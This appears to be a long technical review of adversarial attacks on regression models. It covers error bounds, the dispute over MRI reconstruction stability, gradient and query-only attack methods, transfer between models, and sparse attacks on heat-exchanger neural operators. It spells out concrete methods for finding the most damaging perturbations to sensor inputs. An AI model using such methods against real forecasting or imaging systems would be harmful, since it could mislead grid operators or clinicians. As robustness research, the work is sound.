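With β = 1, the critical radius is n^(−1/(2+d)). Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 for a single input and a thousand data points, and 0.01 for a million. More data makes a model more accurate, so smaller attacks matter. With ten inputs and a million data points, the critical radius is about 0.32, a third of an input's range, because the ordinary error is already so large. Smoothness can raise or lower the critical radius. With one input and a million data points, it is 0.001 for β = 0.5, 0.01 for β = 1 and about 0.002 for β = 4. Rough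 functions vary a lot within a small distance, which helps the attacker. Very smooth functions are easy to learn, so the ordinary error is small and even a small attack can exceed it.

An attack below the critical radius can still be harmful. "The same order" allows for a constant factor, and at the critical radius the attack may roughly double the error, which a grid operator would notice.

The constants also hide the effect that made image classifiers so vulnerable. The theory keeps the number of inputs fixed while the amount of data grows, and it measures r as a straight-line distance. An attacker who can change each of an image's 150,528 colour values by ε can move the image a distance of 388ε. The formula treats ε and 388ε as the same order, although an attacker can do much more with the larger distance.

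Peng and Yang find that the order of the error stays the same even if the attacker can move the input in only one direction. This result is about the worst function in the class, which may vary most in the direction the attacker controls, so it doesn't rule out protecting a particular model by locking down most of its sensors. If some inputs are known to have a gentler effect than others, the error does depend on which ones the attacker can reach. When input i has its own smoothness βᵢ, between 0 and 1, and the attacker can move it by rᵢ, Peng and Yang show that the attack term becomes the largest of the values rᵢ^βᵢ. For a move of 0.01, this value is 0.01 if β = 1 and 0.1 if β = 0.5. The formula is consistent with their simulations, in which a strong attack on x₁ did much more harm than an equally strong attack on x₂ when the true function was √x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 0.5.

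### When ordinary accuracy is enough

No model could avoid the errors described so far, but Peng and Yang also give an example of an error that is entirely the model's fault. Suppose the true answer is always zero, and a model predicts zero everywhere except at a huge number of isolated, evenly spaced points. A random test input will practically never land on one of those points, so the model's average error is zero. But if the points are close enough together, an attacker can reach one from any input with a tiny change, so the error under attack is large everywhere.

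A low average error on test data therefore guarantees nothing under attack. By the split above, however, a model's largest error under attack is at most its largest ordinary error plus the most that the true function can change within the attacker's reach. That change is at most twice the unavoidable error. A regression method that is optimal for the largest ordinary error is therefore within a constant factor of optimal under attack, without any special defence. The midpoint method can improve only the constant. In one of Peng and Yang's simulations with 200 data points, it reduced the error under attack by 19% compared with ordinary local regression.

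Nothing similar holds for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues show that a classifier's excess error under attack is, to within a factor of two, its ordinary excess error plus the probability that an input lies within the attacker's reach of a different label. Excess error is the error above that of the best classifier when nobody attacks. The second part depends on the shape of the decision boundary, because a larger boundary has more inputs close to it. This is why the classifier's smoothing is wider, r^(1/(β+1)) instead of r.

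An intuitive argument gives that exponent. Suppose the probability of the label "1" is mostly above one half but dips below it in a small region of width h. With smoothness β, the dip can be about h^β deep. The classifier can ignore the dip and label everything "1", which lowers ordinary accuracy by about h × h^β = h^(β+1). Or it can keep the dip, which creates a new boundary and exposes every input within r of it to attack, adding about r to the error under attack. Ignoring the dip adds less error when h is less than r^(1/(β+1)).

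For example, take β = 1 and r = 0.01. Erasing a dip of width 0.05 adds about 0.0025 to the loss and keeping it adds about 0.01, so the classifier should erase it. Erasing a dip of width 0.2 adds 0.04, so the classifier should keep it. A regression model does not have this tradeoff. If it keeps a real bump of width and height 0.05, an attacker who can move the input by 0.01 can shift the prediction by only about 0.01, whereas erasing the bump would cause errors of up to 0.05.

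Classifiers that erase real features lose ordinary accuracy, but this trade-off is mostly absent for regression models judged by their largest error. Zhang and colleagues work out a classification case with one input, n data points and an attack radius of n^(−1/2). The best achievable excess error under attack is of order n^(−3/8), but a classifier that must also keep the best possible ordinary accuracy can only reach n^(−1/3). With a million data points, these rates differ by a factor of about 1.8, a modest gap that grows very slowly with more data.

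### The dispute over image reconstruction

These results assume that we know how much the true function varies, which we rarely do. In medical imaging, researchers have tried to address this by comparing the neural network with an older method. If an attack harms both equally, the problem itself is probably sensitive, whereas if it harms only the network, the network is probably the cause.

An MRI scanner doesn't take a picture directly. It measures the spatial frequencies of the image, meaning how strongly broad shapes and fine stripes of every width contribute to it, and to keep scans short it often measures only some of them. A reconstruction method then has to compute the image from incomplete data, which is a regression problem with tens of thousands of outputs. If x₀ is the true image, A is the measurement process and Rec is the reconstruction method, the attacker's problem is to

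maximise ‖Rec(Ax₀ + e) − x₀‖₂ subject to ‖e‖₂ ≤ η

Here e is the disturbance added to the measurements and η is the budget. The reference is the original truth, because disturbing the data doesn't change the patient's knee. Attackers seldom target MRI scanners, but the worst case is an upper limit on the harm that noise and faulty equipment could do.

The usual baseline for comparison is total-variation minimisation. Among all the images that agree with the measurements to within η, it picks the one with the smallest total difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. For suitable images and measurements, its error is provably at most a constant times η.

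*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (Antun and colleagues, 2020) started the dispute by reporting that tiny perturbations caused severe artefacts in networks' reconstructions. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020) found networks at least as robust as total-variation minimisation in every setting tested. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) found both networks and classical methods vulnerable. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) used small perturbations to make networks draw a white line that wasn't in the original image.

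| Study | Networks attacked | Classical method attacked | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antun and colleagues | Several existing networks | None | Judged by eye from the images |
| Genzel and colleagues | More than 25, mostly trained with added noise | Total-variation minimisation | True image |
| Darestani and colleagues | U-Net, VarNet and an untrained network | A related method that favours sparse images | Image from complete measurements |
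| Buğday and colleagues | Pretrained U-Net and VarNet | None | The network's own clean image, with a line added |

Part of the disagreement comes from which methods the researchers attacked. Antun and colleagues designed their perturbations for networks, applied them to classical methods, and concluded that the classical methods "are not affected by the perturbation". This was an unfair test, because an attack tailored to one model usually does less harm to another. Darestani and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each method on ten knee images. Perturbations designed for the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on the classical method, as Antun and colleagues had found. But perturbations designed for the classical method badly damaged its images and had only a mild effect on the U-Net.

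Genzel and colleagues and Darestani and colleagues got fairly similar results, though their conclusions sound contradictory. Both teams found that tailored attacks harm networks and classical methods alike. Genzel and colleagues call the networks robust because their errors were no larger than the classical benchmark's, while Darestani and colleagues call every method vulnerable because all of them produced worse images under attack. Darestani and colleagues also warn against ranking the methods, since a method may look robust only because the search missed its worst perturbation.

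Genzel and colleagues have the best evidence on how much of the error is the network's fault. In one experiment, the true images were made of random ellipses, and the methods reconstructed 65,536 pixels from measurements of 10,941 frequencies. With a disturbance of up to 3% of the measurements' size, the networks' errors were almost invisible. With the largest disturbances, false ellipses appeared. The researchers then ran total-variation minimisation on measurements with an 8% disturbance designed to cause errors in a network, and the result contained the same false ellipses. The attack had in effect added the ellipses to the measurements, so a method that ignored them would also have missed real ones.

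Darestani and colleagues found that attacks on networks transferred much less to their classical method. They used images of knees instead of ellipses, a different classical method and a different pattern of measured frequencies, any of which might explain the difference. The pattern certainly matters. Genzel and colleagues mostly measured frequencies along lines radiating from the centre. When they switched to the parallel lines that Darestani and colleagues also used, both the network and total-variation minimisation became easier to attack, even though the scanner measured 23% of the frequencies instead of 17%. Parallel lines record some image features very weakly, so a small disturbance can imitate or hide them, and that part of the error comes from the scanner's settings.

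Training also affects how stable a model is. Genzel and colleagues added random noise to the measurements during training, which Antun and colleagues apparently did not. They trained the same type of network on handwritten digits with and without noise. The error under attack rose sharply for the network trained without noise once the disturbance reached about 15%. In a CT experiment, the network trained with noise already did clearly better at a disturbance of 1%. This kind of instability is plainly the model's fault, and adding noise during training is an easy remedy, at least for these networks.

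Training on noiseless data may also help explain the results of Buğday and colleagues. They limited the change to any single measurement to 10⁻⁶, and checked that it was invisible by computing the simplest possible image from the measurements, without a network. That image changed by 1 to 2% on average. The networks' images changed far more. On knees scanned with several receiver coils, the U-Net's images changed by 23% and VarNet's by 42%. On brains, they changed by 76% and 10%, respectively. Since the simple image barely changed, the false details probably came from the networks rather than the measurements. Networks for this data set usually learn from noiseless pairs of measurements and images, the practice Genzel and colleagues warn about. But Buğday and colleagues didn't attack a classical method, so their experiment can't show that networks are worse than classical methods.

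It's also unclear how precise the attack was. The attacker wanted to add a short line and leave everything else alone, but a change of 76% is much more than a short line should cause. Buğday and colleagues take the tiny final value of the attacker's objective, around 10⁻⁸ or less, as a sign of success. It is a good sign only if the pixel values aren't also tiny, and the 76% change suggests that they are.

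They conclude that the literature tends to describe classical methods as stable and networks as unstable, but that there is no consensus. The studies that attacked both kinds of method don't support that tendency, and suggest instead that networks trained with noise are about as stable as the classical methods and that much of the remaining error comes from incomplete measurements.

Genzel and colleagues also combined regression and classification in one experiment. They reconstructed handwritten digits from 300 measurements each and passed the images to an ordinary digit classifier, and this time the attacker tried to change the label. Accuracy was nearly perfect for small disturbances and fell to zero for larger ones. This happened with both the networks and total-variation minimisation, even though people could still read the digits in the reconstructed images. A small change in the reconstruction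 was enough to move it across the classifier's decision boundary.

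## How does an attacker find the most damaging change?

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, says that in theory an attack on classifiers can be turned into an attack on regression models by changing the objective. This is mostly right, but standard gradient attacks cannot take a first step with the most convenient objective.

### The zero gradient at the clean input

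An attacker often doesn't know the correct answer, so the natural choice is to measure damage from the model's own clean prediction:

D(δ) = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this in its attacks on large pretrained forecasting models, because nobody knows the future values when the forecast is made.

A gradient attack on D needs the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives that says how much each output moves when each input moves. By the chain rule,

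∇D(δ) = 2 J(x + δ)ᵀ [f(x + δ) − f(x)]

At δ = 0 the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero for every model and every input. The clean input is a minimum of D, because D is zero there and never negative. The fast gradient sign method moves each input by ε times the sign of its gradient, which is zero here, so it returns the clean input unchanged. Projected gradient descent doesn't move either if it starts there, however many steps it takes. Balda and colleagues point out this problem. A tester who missed it would record no damage and might conclude that the model was perfectly robust.

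Take a model with two inputs, two outputs and the Jacobian diag(3, 1), so that the first output moves three times as far as the first input and the second output moves exactly as far as the second input. A perturbation (a, b) then gives D = 9a² + b², with gradient (18a, 2b). If the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, then

9a² + b² ≤ 9(a² + b²) ≤ 0.09

The largest possible shift is therefore 0.3, and the attacker achieves it with (0.1, 0) or (−0.1, 0). For a nonlinear model, 0.3 is only a first-order estimate.

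The simplest remedy is to start from a small random perturbation. At (0.01, 0.01), the gradient is (0.18, 0.02). A full-budget step in that direction ends at about (0.099, 0.011) and shifts the output by 0.298, almost the maximum. A start close to the second axis takes more steps, but each step multiplies the ratio of the first component to the second by nine.

An attacker who knows the correct answer y can use it as the reference instead, as Nguyen and Raff do. The gradient at the clean input becomes 2Jᵀ[f(x) − y], which is usually nonzero because models are rarely exactly right. But it points towards increasing the existing error, and a different change may do more damage. Suppose the first output is correct and the second is 0.01 too high. The gradient is (0, 0.02), so a one-step ℓ2 attack uses the whole budget on the second input and produces an error of 0.11, when the same budget could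 have produced an error of 0.30.

The third remedy doesn't use the gradient of D. The attacker computes J and finds the input direction v that it stretches most, called the leading singular direction. If J stretches v by a factor of σ, the best first-order perturbation is ±εv, which shifts the output by εσ. In the example, v is (1, 0) and σ is 3, so the shift is 0.3. Random noise of the same length would typically shift the output by 0.22, which isn't much less. With 100 inputs, one stretched by 3 and the rest by 1, the best perturbation would still shift the output by 0.3, but random noise would typically shift it by only about 0.10.

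Any method that uses J only at the clean input can miss damage that comes from curvature. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) warn in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* that higher-order terms matter when the Jacobian predicts no change from a perturbation. Suppose a model forecasts a town's electricity demand as 400 + 5(T − 18)² megawatts at temperature T. At 18 °C the slope is zero, so a first-order attacker expects a false reading to leave the forecast unchanged, but a reading of 20 °C adds 20 megawatts. A random start solves this problem too, because the slope is nonzero even at 18.1 °C.

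Attacks on classifiers also run into vanishing gradients, but for another reason. The usual classification loss depends on the probability the model gives the correct label, and it flattens out as that probability approaches one. If the correct label's score is 20 higher than its only rival's, the rival's probability is about two in a billion, and the gradient is so small that rounding errors can distort it. Attackers avoid this by using the scores instead of the probabilities. Useless gradients have made some defences look stronger than they were. Balda and colleagues report that later attacks got past seven of nine defences that had been presented at a 2018 conference as able to withstand white-box attackers.

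The gradient of a squared error instead grows as the output moves away from the reference, so a regression attack tends to speed up once it has left the clean input.

### Using the Jacobian

Balda and colleagues treat attacks as convex programs. In a convex program, someone minimises a bowl-shaped or flat function over a region with no dents, so any local minimum is also the global one and computers can usually find it quickly. A classifier's margin L isn't convex, but its straight-line approximation near x is:

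minimise L(x) + δᵀ∇L(x) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

With an ℓ∞ budget, the solution is −ε · sign(∇L(x)), a version of the fast gradient sign method. An attacker can also add convex constraints, such as upper and lower limits on each sensor reading.

For a regression model, the corresponding problem is

maximise ‖Jδ‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This function is also convex, but now the attacker wants to maximize it rather than minimize it. The maximum lies on the boundary of the allowed changes, where there can be many separate peaks. How hard it is to find depends on the budget. With an ℓ2 budget, the most damaging change is along the leading singular direction. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the most damaging change alters only the input with the longest column in J. With the usual ℓ∞ budget, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

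The attacker should move each input by the full ε, but whether to move it up or down depends on the other inputs. Suppose J has the columns (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and ε is 0.1. If both inputs go up, the output moves by (0, 0.2), a distance of 0.2. If the first goes up and the second goes down, the output moves by (0.4, 0), twice as far. With 40 inputs there are about half a trillion combinations to check. Balda and colleagues instead choose a direction for the input with the largest effect, then move each further input in the direction that reinforces the total so far. This is fast but doesn't guarantee the best answer. If the model has only one output, the attacker just moves every input in the direction that raises the output, or every input in the direction that lowers it.

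Storing J can also be impractical. For a network that maps one 680 by 480 pixel colour image to another, J has nearly a trillion entries. Balda and colleagues instead approximate the damage itself with a linear function, which requires only a gradient. They start from a random point so that the gradient isn't zero.

They tested these attacks on autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, and on a network that adds colour to grey photographs. On the colouring network, recomputing the approximation several times during the attack, instead of computing it once, worsened the output by more than 10 decibels, so the mean squared error grew more than tenfold. On an autoencoder for handwritten digits, the one-shot attack based on J was competitive with the repeated ones, but one Jacobian is enough only if the network is nearly linear within the budget.

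*An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* (Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues, 2021) develops a similar attack for several measures of damage. The choice of measure affects how hard the search is. If damage is the largest error in any single output, the search is easy under an ℓ∞ budget. The attacker picks the row of J with the largest sum of absolute values and moves each input in the direction given by the sign of its entry in that row.

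Their attack also uses the correct answer, but only at the end. To first order, δ and −δ shift the output equally far, so the attacker tries both and keeps the one that gives the larger error. If the first output in the diag(3, 1) example is 0.05 too high, (0.1, 0) gives an error of 0.35 and (−0.1, 0) gives 0.25.

The table shows the average error on four data sets with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, where the inputs are scaled to a standard deviation of one.

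| Predicted quantity | No attack | Random noise | Jacobian attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.0064 | 0.0065 | 0.0103 |
| Wine quality | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Age of abalone (a shellfish) | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.40 |
| Flight arrival time | 0.0092 | 0.0096 | 0.0209 |

The attack more than doubled the error for flight arrivals, while random noise barely changed the error and slightly reduced it on wine. Random noise is a weak baseline, though, and Gupta and colleagues don't compare their attack with an ordinary gradient attack. They report that refining their perturbations with projected gradient steps helped only marginally, so these fairly small networks were probably close to linear within the budget.

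### The smallest change that moves the output by a set amount

An attacker who wants a particular shift can turn the problem round and look for the cheapest way to get it. The Carlini–Wagner attack does this for classifiers. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for as long as the target label's score trails the best of the others. Meng and colleagues replaced the gap between scores with the shortfall from a numerical goal:

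minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂ + c · max(g(x) + t − g(x′), 0)

Here g is the regression model, x′ is the altered input and t is the desired shift. The penalty is zero once the output has risen by t, and after that the attack can improve only by shrinking the perturbation. c sets the weight of the shortfall, and the algorithm adjusts it by binary search. Since the target output lies above the clean prediction, the penalty normally has a nonzero gradient at the clean input, so the attack doesn't stall.

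For a linear model, the smallest perturbation that shifts the output by t has size t ÷ ‖∇g‖₂. The same rule of thumb applies to a classifier, with the margin in place of t. If the gradient has length 2, shifting the output by 0.2 requires a perturbation of 0.1.

Meng and colleagues tested attacks on brain-signal (EEG) data from 15 people in a driving experiment and 17 in a reaction-time test. They attacked a linear model and a small neural network, comparing the Carlini–Wagner version with an iterated fast gradient sign attack that used the same penalty. The target was an increase of t = 0.2 in the model's output. On people outside the training data, the Carlini–Wagner version raised the average output by 0.200 in all four cases. The sign attack raised it by 0.227 to 0.260 and used perturbations three to four times as large, but it needed much less computation.

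Even when an attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time on two models, it can need a much larger perturbation for one than for the other. The Carlini–Wagner version needed a perturbation of 3.70 to shift the reaction-time network's output by 0.2 when the network was trained on the same person's recordings, but only 0.53 when it was trained on other people's.

Koren, Ke and colleagues (2021) object in *Adversarial Interaction Attack* that Meng and colleagues' penalty guarantees only a minimum shift and doesn't stop the output from going further. The results suggest that this is a fair criticism of the sign attack, but the Carlini–Wagner version's objective discourages shifts beyond t, and its output did stop there.

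### Searching without gradients

Some attackers can submit inputs and see the outputs but can't look inside the model. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) distinguishes between classifier attacks that use the model's scores and those that use only the top label. An attacker who sees only labels learns little from most queries because the label usually stays the same. Such an attacker typically begins by searching for the decision boundary. A regression model's ordinary output is a number that changes with almost any change to the input.

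The most direct way to use these numbers is finite differences. The attacker raises one input by a small amount h, divides the change in the output by h, and repeats this for every input. Each query returns all the outputs, so the attacker can approximate the Jacobian of a model with n inputs in n + 1 queries. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,529 queries, but the heat-exchanger models, with 102 inputs, take only 103. An attacker who can reach just three sensors needs four queries. Limited access reduces the damage an attacker can do, but it also means the attacker needs far fewer queries to find the best attack.

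The zero gradient also causes trouble if the attacker takes differences of the damage D instead of the outputs. At the clean input, raising or lowering any input that matters increases D. A one-sided difference, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' formula for attacking forecasting models, is therefore positive for all of these inputs. An attacker who starts there and follows the signs raises every one of them, even if their effects cancel. With the Jacobian columns (2, 1) and (−2, 1), this attacker gets a shift of 0.2 and makes no further progress, although 0.4 is possible. Starting from a random point or estimating the full Jacobian avoids this problem.

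Rounding and noise can make finite differences inaccurate. If a model rounds its forecast to the nearest 10 megawatts, an input change that shifts the forecast by 2 megawatts will usually seem to have no effect. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) reports that changing one input at a time was numerically unstable even with full access to the network. The researchers instead ran many randomly perturbed copies of an input through the network, fitted a linear regression to the results and took the singular directions of the fitted matrix. An outsider couldn't hold the network's activation functions fixed, as the researchers did, but could fit the same kind of regression.

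Other methods search without estimating slopes. Zhang and colleagues also use SimBA, a random search that tries a small step in some direction, keeps it if the damage grows and otherwise tries the opposite step. Evolutionary search maintains a population of perturbations, combines them and keeps the better ones. It can handle large jumps and the choice of which inputs to change, but it needs many queries. Roy and colleagues' version, differential evolution, allows about 6,000 trials to find a one-input attack on a heat-exchanger model. Numerical outputs help here too, because the attacker can rank perturbations that fall short of the goal. If the model returned only labels, the attacker couldn't tell which of the failed perturbations came closest to flipping the label.

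### Do perturbations transfer between regression models?

An attacker who can't query the target can attack a substitute model and hope that the perturbation also works on the target. This often succeeds with image classifiers, although *Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses that there is no guarantee. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes earlier findings that link transfer to perturbations aligned with the models' weights.

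For regression models, this alignment directly determines the damage. Take two linear models with one output each. A perturbation of length ε that is optimal against the first shifts the second by

ε · ‖∇g₂‖ · cos θ

where g₂ is the second model and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If cos θ is 0.4, the attacker gets 40% of the worst possible shift, which might still be enough to flip a classifier's label.

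The evidence on whether perturbations transfer between models is mixed. Meng and colleagues tested perturbations made for their linear model on their neural network, and vice versa. The perturbations still changed the output dramatically, but less than they changed the output of the model they were made for. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work by Mode and Hoque, who found that perturbations transferred between three types of neural network for forecasting.

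Koren and colleagues found that attacks transferred well from a convolutional network to a recurrent one, but poorly in the other direction. They attacked two networks that predict how one person will react to another's movements, and tried to replace the whole predicted reaction with a different one, such as a punch instead of a handshake. They asked 82 people how close the output had to be to count as the target reaction. At the larger budgets, perturbations made for the convolutional network worked on the recurrent one more than 80% of the time for almost all targets. In the other direction, the average success rate was about 30% regardless of the budget. Koren and colleagues suspect that the convolutional network is more robust, since it was also harder to attack directly. With only two networks, it's hard to tell whether the architecture is the reason.

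A forecasting model that reads the last 24 hourly values uses the same noon reading in 24 successive forecasts. Ordinary attacks compute a separate perturbation for each forecast, so they may raise the noon reading in one and lower it in the next. An attacker who alters the record itself can't do that. Su and colleagues add up the gradients from all the forecasts that use a reading and choose one change for it. Their method transferred better than the ordinary attacks, even when those could change the same reading differently in each forecast. This may be because a change that has to work for many forecasts depends less on the quirks of one model.

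Some transfer between regression models is unavoidable and isn't a flaw. Two accurate models approximate the same true function, so their gradients have much in common, and a false temperature reading should distort every good demand forecast in much the same way. Genzel and colleagues found false ellipses in images from both a network and a classical method, which is probably another example.

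## How much damage can an attacker do with only a few inputs?

The linear model used earlier has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1. An attacker who can change every input by up to 0.05 can shift the output by up to 0.5. If the attacker has broken into only five of the sensors, the largest possible shift is 5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.025, a twentieth as much. To shift the output by 0.5 through those five inputs, the attacker would have to change each by 1.0.

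Suppose instead that five of the inputs each have a weight of 1.0 and the other 95 share a total weight of 5 (about 0.053 each). The weights still add up to 10, so an attacker with full access can still shift the output by 0.5. But an attacker who controls only the five heavy inputs can shift it by 0.25, ten times as much as in the equal-weight model.

Attacks on images combine tiny changes to many thousands of pixels, so their success depends on the model's total sensitivity and hardly at all on how that sensitivity is distributed. A test that lets the attacker change every input therefore can't distinguish two models that have the same total sensitivity but distribute it differently. When the attacker can change only a few inputs, the damage depends on how concentrated the sensitivity is and on whether the attacker can change the most sensitive inputs.

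Concentration helps an attacker who can choose which inputs to change, as is usually possible in a sparse attack, because the attacker will pick the heavy ones. It usually hinders an attacker with a fixed access set. Five inputs drawn at random from the concentrated model include none of the heavy ones 77% of the time, and the largest shift is then only 0.013. Averaged over all possible sets of five, the largest shift is the same in both models, 0.025.

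Some access sets deliberately exclude the most useful inputs. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) considers an attacker who wants to distort the forecasts of certain time series but can only alter a small number of other series, with a cap on each change. A series' own past is usually the best guide to its future, so the attacker probably can't change many of the inputs to which the model is most sensitive.

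### Measuring concentration

Roy and colleagues summarise concentration in a single number, the effective perturbation dimension. Let sᵢ be the length of column i of the Jacobian, which is how far the whole output moves per unit of change in input i. For a model with d inputs,

d_eff = (s₁ + … + s_d)² ÷ (s₁² + … + s_d²)

d_eff equals d if every input matters equally and 1 if only one input matters. In a linear model with one output, sᵢ is the absolute value of input i's weight. The equal-weight model has d_eff = 10² ÷ (100 × 0.1²) = 100. The concentrated model has d_eff = 10² ÷ (5 × 1² + 95 × 0.053²), or about 19. This is well above 5 because the 95 inputs with small weights still account for half of the total weight.

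Roy and colleagues use d_eff to put a lower limit on what a one-input attack can achieve. Let s_max be the largest of the sᵢ. No sᵢ exceeds it, so

s₁² + … + s_d² ≤ s_max × (s₁ + … + s_d)

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

s_max ÷ √(s₁² + … + s_d²) ≥ 1 ÷ √d_eff

The left-hand side can be read as the share of the full-access damage that an attacker can do with the single best input. On this reading, an attacker using that input could do at least half of the full-access damage to a model with d_eff = 4, and at least a tenth to a model with d_eff = 100.

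The inequality is correct, but this interpretation requires the columns of the Jacobian to be orthogonal, so that the effects of different inputs neither reinforce nor cancel one another. Under that assumption, an attacker who can change every input by up to ε can shift the output by ε√(s₁² + … + s_d²). A model with one output can't satisfy the assumption if more than one input matters, because all the effects lie along the same line. The attacker can make them add up, which gives a larger shift of ε(s₁ + … + s_d). In the equal-weight model, changing one input shifts the output by 0.005, which is 1% of the maximum shift of 0.5. Under this interpretation, the bound would guarantee 10%. Changing one heavily weighted input in the concentrated model gives 10% of the maximum, compared with a supposed guarantee of at least 23%.

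Columns that cancel don't help the defender either. The attacker decides whether each input goes up or down, and can often turn a cancellation into a reinforcement by flipping a sign. Averaged over every combination of signs, the squared shift is exactly ε²(s₁² + … + s_d²), so at least one combination does that well or better. Full access is therefore always at least as damaging as it would be with orthogonal columns, which means that orthogonality is the case in which one input achieves the largest share. Without the assumption, the guaranteed share is only

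s_max ÷ (s₁ + … + s_d) ≥ 1 ÷ d_eff

This gives 1% and about 5% for the two linear models, and both do satisfy it.

Roy and colleagues defend their assumption by noting that their models have far more outputs than inputs and that the average cosine similarity between columns was below 0.05. Having many outputs makes orthogonal columns possible but doesn't guarantee them. An average near zero could also come from strongly aligned pairs of columns canceling out strongly opposed pairs.

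A follow-up, *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026), describes d_eff in terms of a different quantity, how fast the Jacobian's singular values decay. A model with one output has only one nonzero singular value, so this version couldn't distinguish the two linear models.

### A heat exchanger with 102 inputs

Roy and colleagues attacked neural operators, networks that learn to imitate a physics simulator and run much faster. Here the simulator computes the flow through a heat exchanger. The inputs are the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature, and the heat flux through the wall at 100 points along the channel. The outputs are the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points, or 15,908 numbers in all. The researchers ran 1,546 simulations, trained the models on 1,236 of them, and attacked the models on the other 310.

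The study compared four architectures. MIMONet encodes the inputs and the location separately, joins the results and passes them through one network. NOMAD multiplies the encoded inputs by the encoded location before decoding them. S-DeepONet reads the heat flux values in sequence with a recurrent network. For each output field, POD-DeepONet predicts how to mix 32 fixed patterns from the training simulations. Before any attack, all four had an average error of about 1.3 to 1.5%.

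The attacker could replace any 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the 102 inputs and could see only the model's outputs. Each new value had to lie within one standard deviation of the training mean, so an input that started far from the mean could move by more than one standard deviation. For example, an inlet velocity of 4.0 metres per second could become 4.77, a change of almost three standard deviations. An evolutionary search, adapted from an attack that changes a single pixel of an image, looked for the replacements that shifted the output most. An attack succeeded if it shifted the output by more than the tolerance, measured as a share of the size of the original prediction.

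The table shows the success rates at a 30% tolerance.

| Model | d_eff | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 10 inputs, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% | 0.6% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% | 1.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 8.7% |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 8.7% |

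The number of inputs matters about as much as the tolerance. At a 40% tolerance, one-input attacks never succeeded. Attacks on S-DeepONet succeeded 77.7% of the time with three inputs and 99.0% with ten, but attacks on NOMAD succeeded only 17.1% of the time with ten, and attacks on MIMONet and POD-DeepONet never succeeded with any number. At a 10% tolerance, three inputs were enough to make every model fail on every sample.

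The search didn't always find the worst attack, so these rates are lower limits. On POD-DeepONet at a 20% tolerance, the success rate fell from 73.6% with three inputs to 71.9% with ten, although an attacker who can change ten inputs could change only the best three. In a separate comparison, projected gradient descent succeeded more often than the evolutionary search on NOMAD with ten inputs (82% against 66%), but much less often on S-DeepONet with three inputs (6% against 94%). Roy and colleagues attribute such failures to poor gradients. But their gradient attack took 100 steps of 0.01, which can move an input by at most one standard deviation from its starting point, and this limit may explain part of the gap.

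They also tried 50 random perturbations per sample, with the same limits on values and number of inputs. These succeeded at most 8.7% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the weaknesses are structural. For one-input attacks, this is weaker evidence than it seems. On every model except S-DeepONet, all the successful one-input attacks changed the inlet velocity or temperature, and a random draw from 102 inputs picks one of those two only 2% of the time. The low random rates may mainly show that most inputs hardly matter. Putting random values into the velocity input alone would be more useful, because it would show what an ordinary faulty sensor does.

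### Why the most concentrated model wasn't the easiest to attack

POD-DeepONet's d_eff of 1.02 means that one input accounts for about 99% of its sensitivity. When the attacker could change only one input, it was the easiest model to attack at tolerances of 20% and 30%, but S-DeepONet became easier to attack once the attacker could change three.

Roy and colleagues explain this by how concentrated a model's sensitivity is and how large it is. POD-DeepONet's sensitivity is concentrated but weak. They report that its Jacobian columns have an average length of 0.0003, compared with 0.0008 for S-DeepONet and about 0.0022 for the other two models. They add that building the output from 32 fixed patterns caps the error.

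Neither part of this argument is very convincing. The average is low because POD-DeepONet barely responds to any of the 100 heat flux values, so it doesn't show how sensitive the model is to the input that does matter. The paper's formula for magnitude is √(s₁² + … + s_d²), which equals 102 times the average length divided by √d_eff. This gives roughly 0.030 for POD-DeepONet, 0.039 for S-DeepONet, 0.040 for NOMAD and 0.042 for MIMONet, so the four models are much closer in magnitude than their averages are. The paper lists the averages under the heading for this quantity when it compares its theory with the experiments. The fixed patterns restrict the shape of an error but not its size, because the model can still use far too much of one pattern.

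A simpler explanation is that POD-DeepONet has only one input worth attacking. Once the attacker has changed it, the other nine changes add almost nothing, and the search picked heat flux points for them more or less at random. S-DeepONet has several influential inputs, and the attacker can combine their effects. Its recurrent network processes the heat flux from one end of the channel to the other, so the last few values affect its final state most, and the search concentrated on those points.

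A low d_eff therefore means an attacker can do much of the damage with the single best input and that further inputs add little. It doesn't measure how large the damage is.

### How much of the shift was legitimate?

All of these success rates are based on the shift from the model's prediction on the unaltered input. Roy and colleagues don't report rerunning the simulator on any altered input, so they can't separate the model's errors from changes that a perfect model would also predict.

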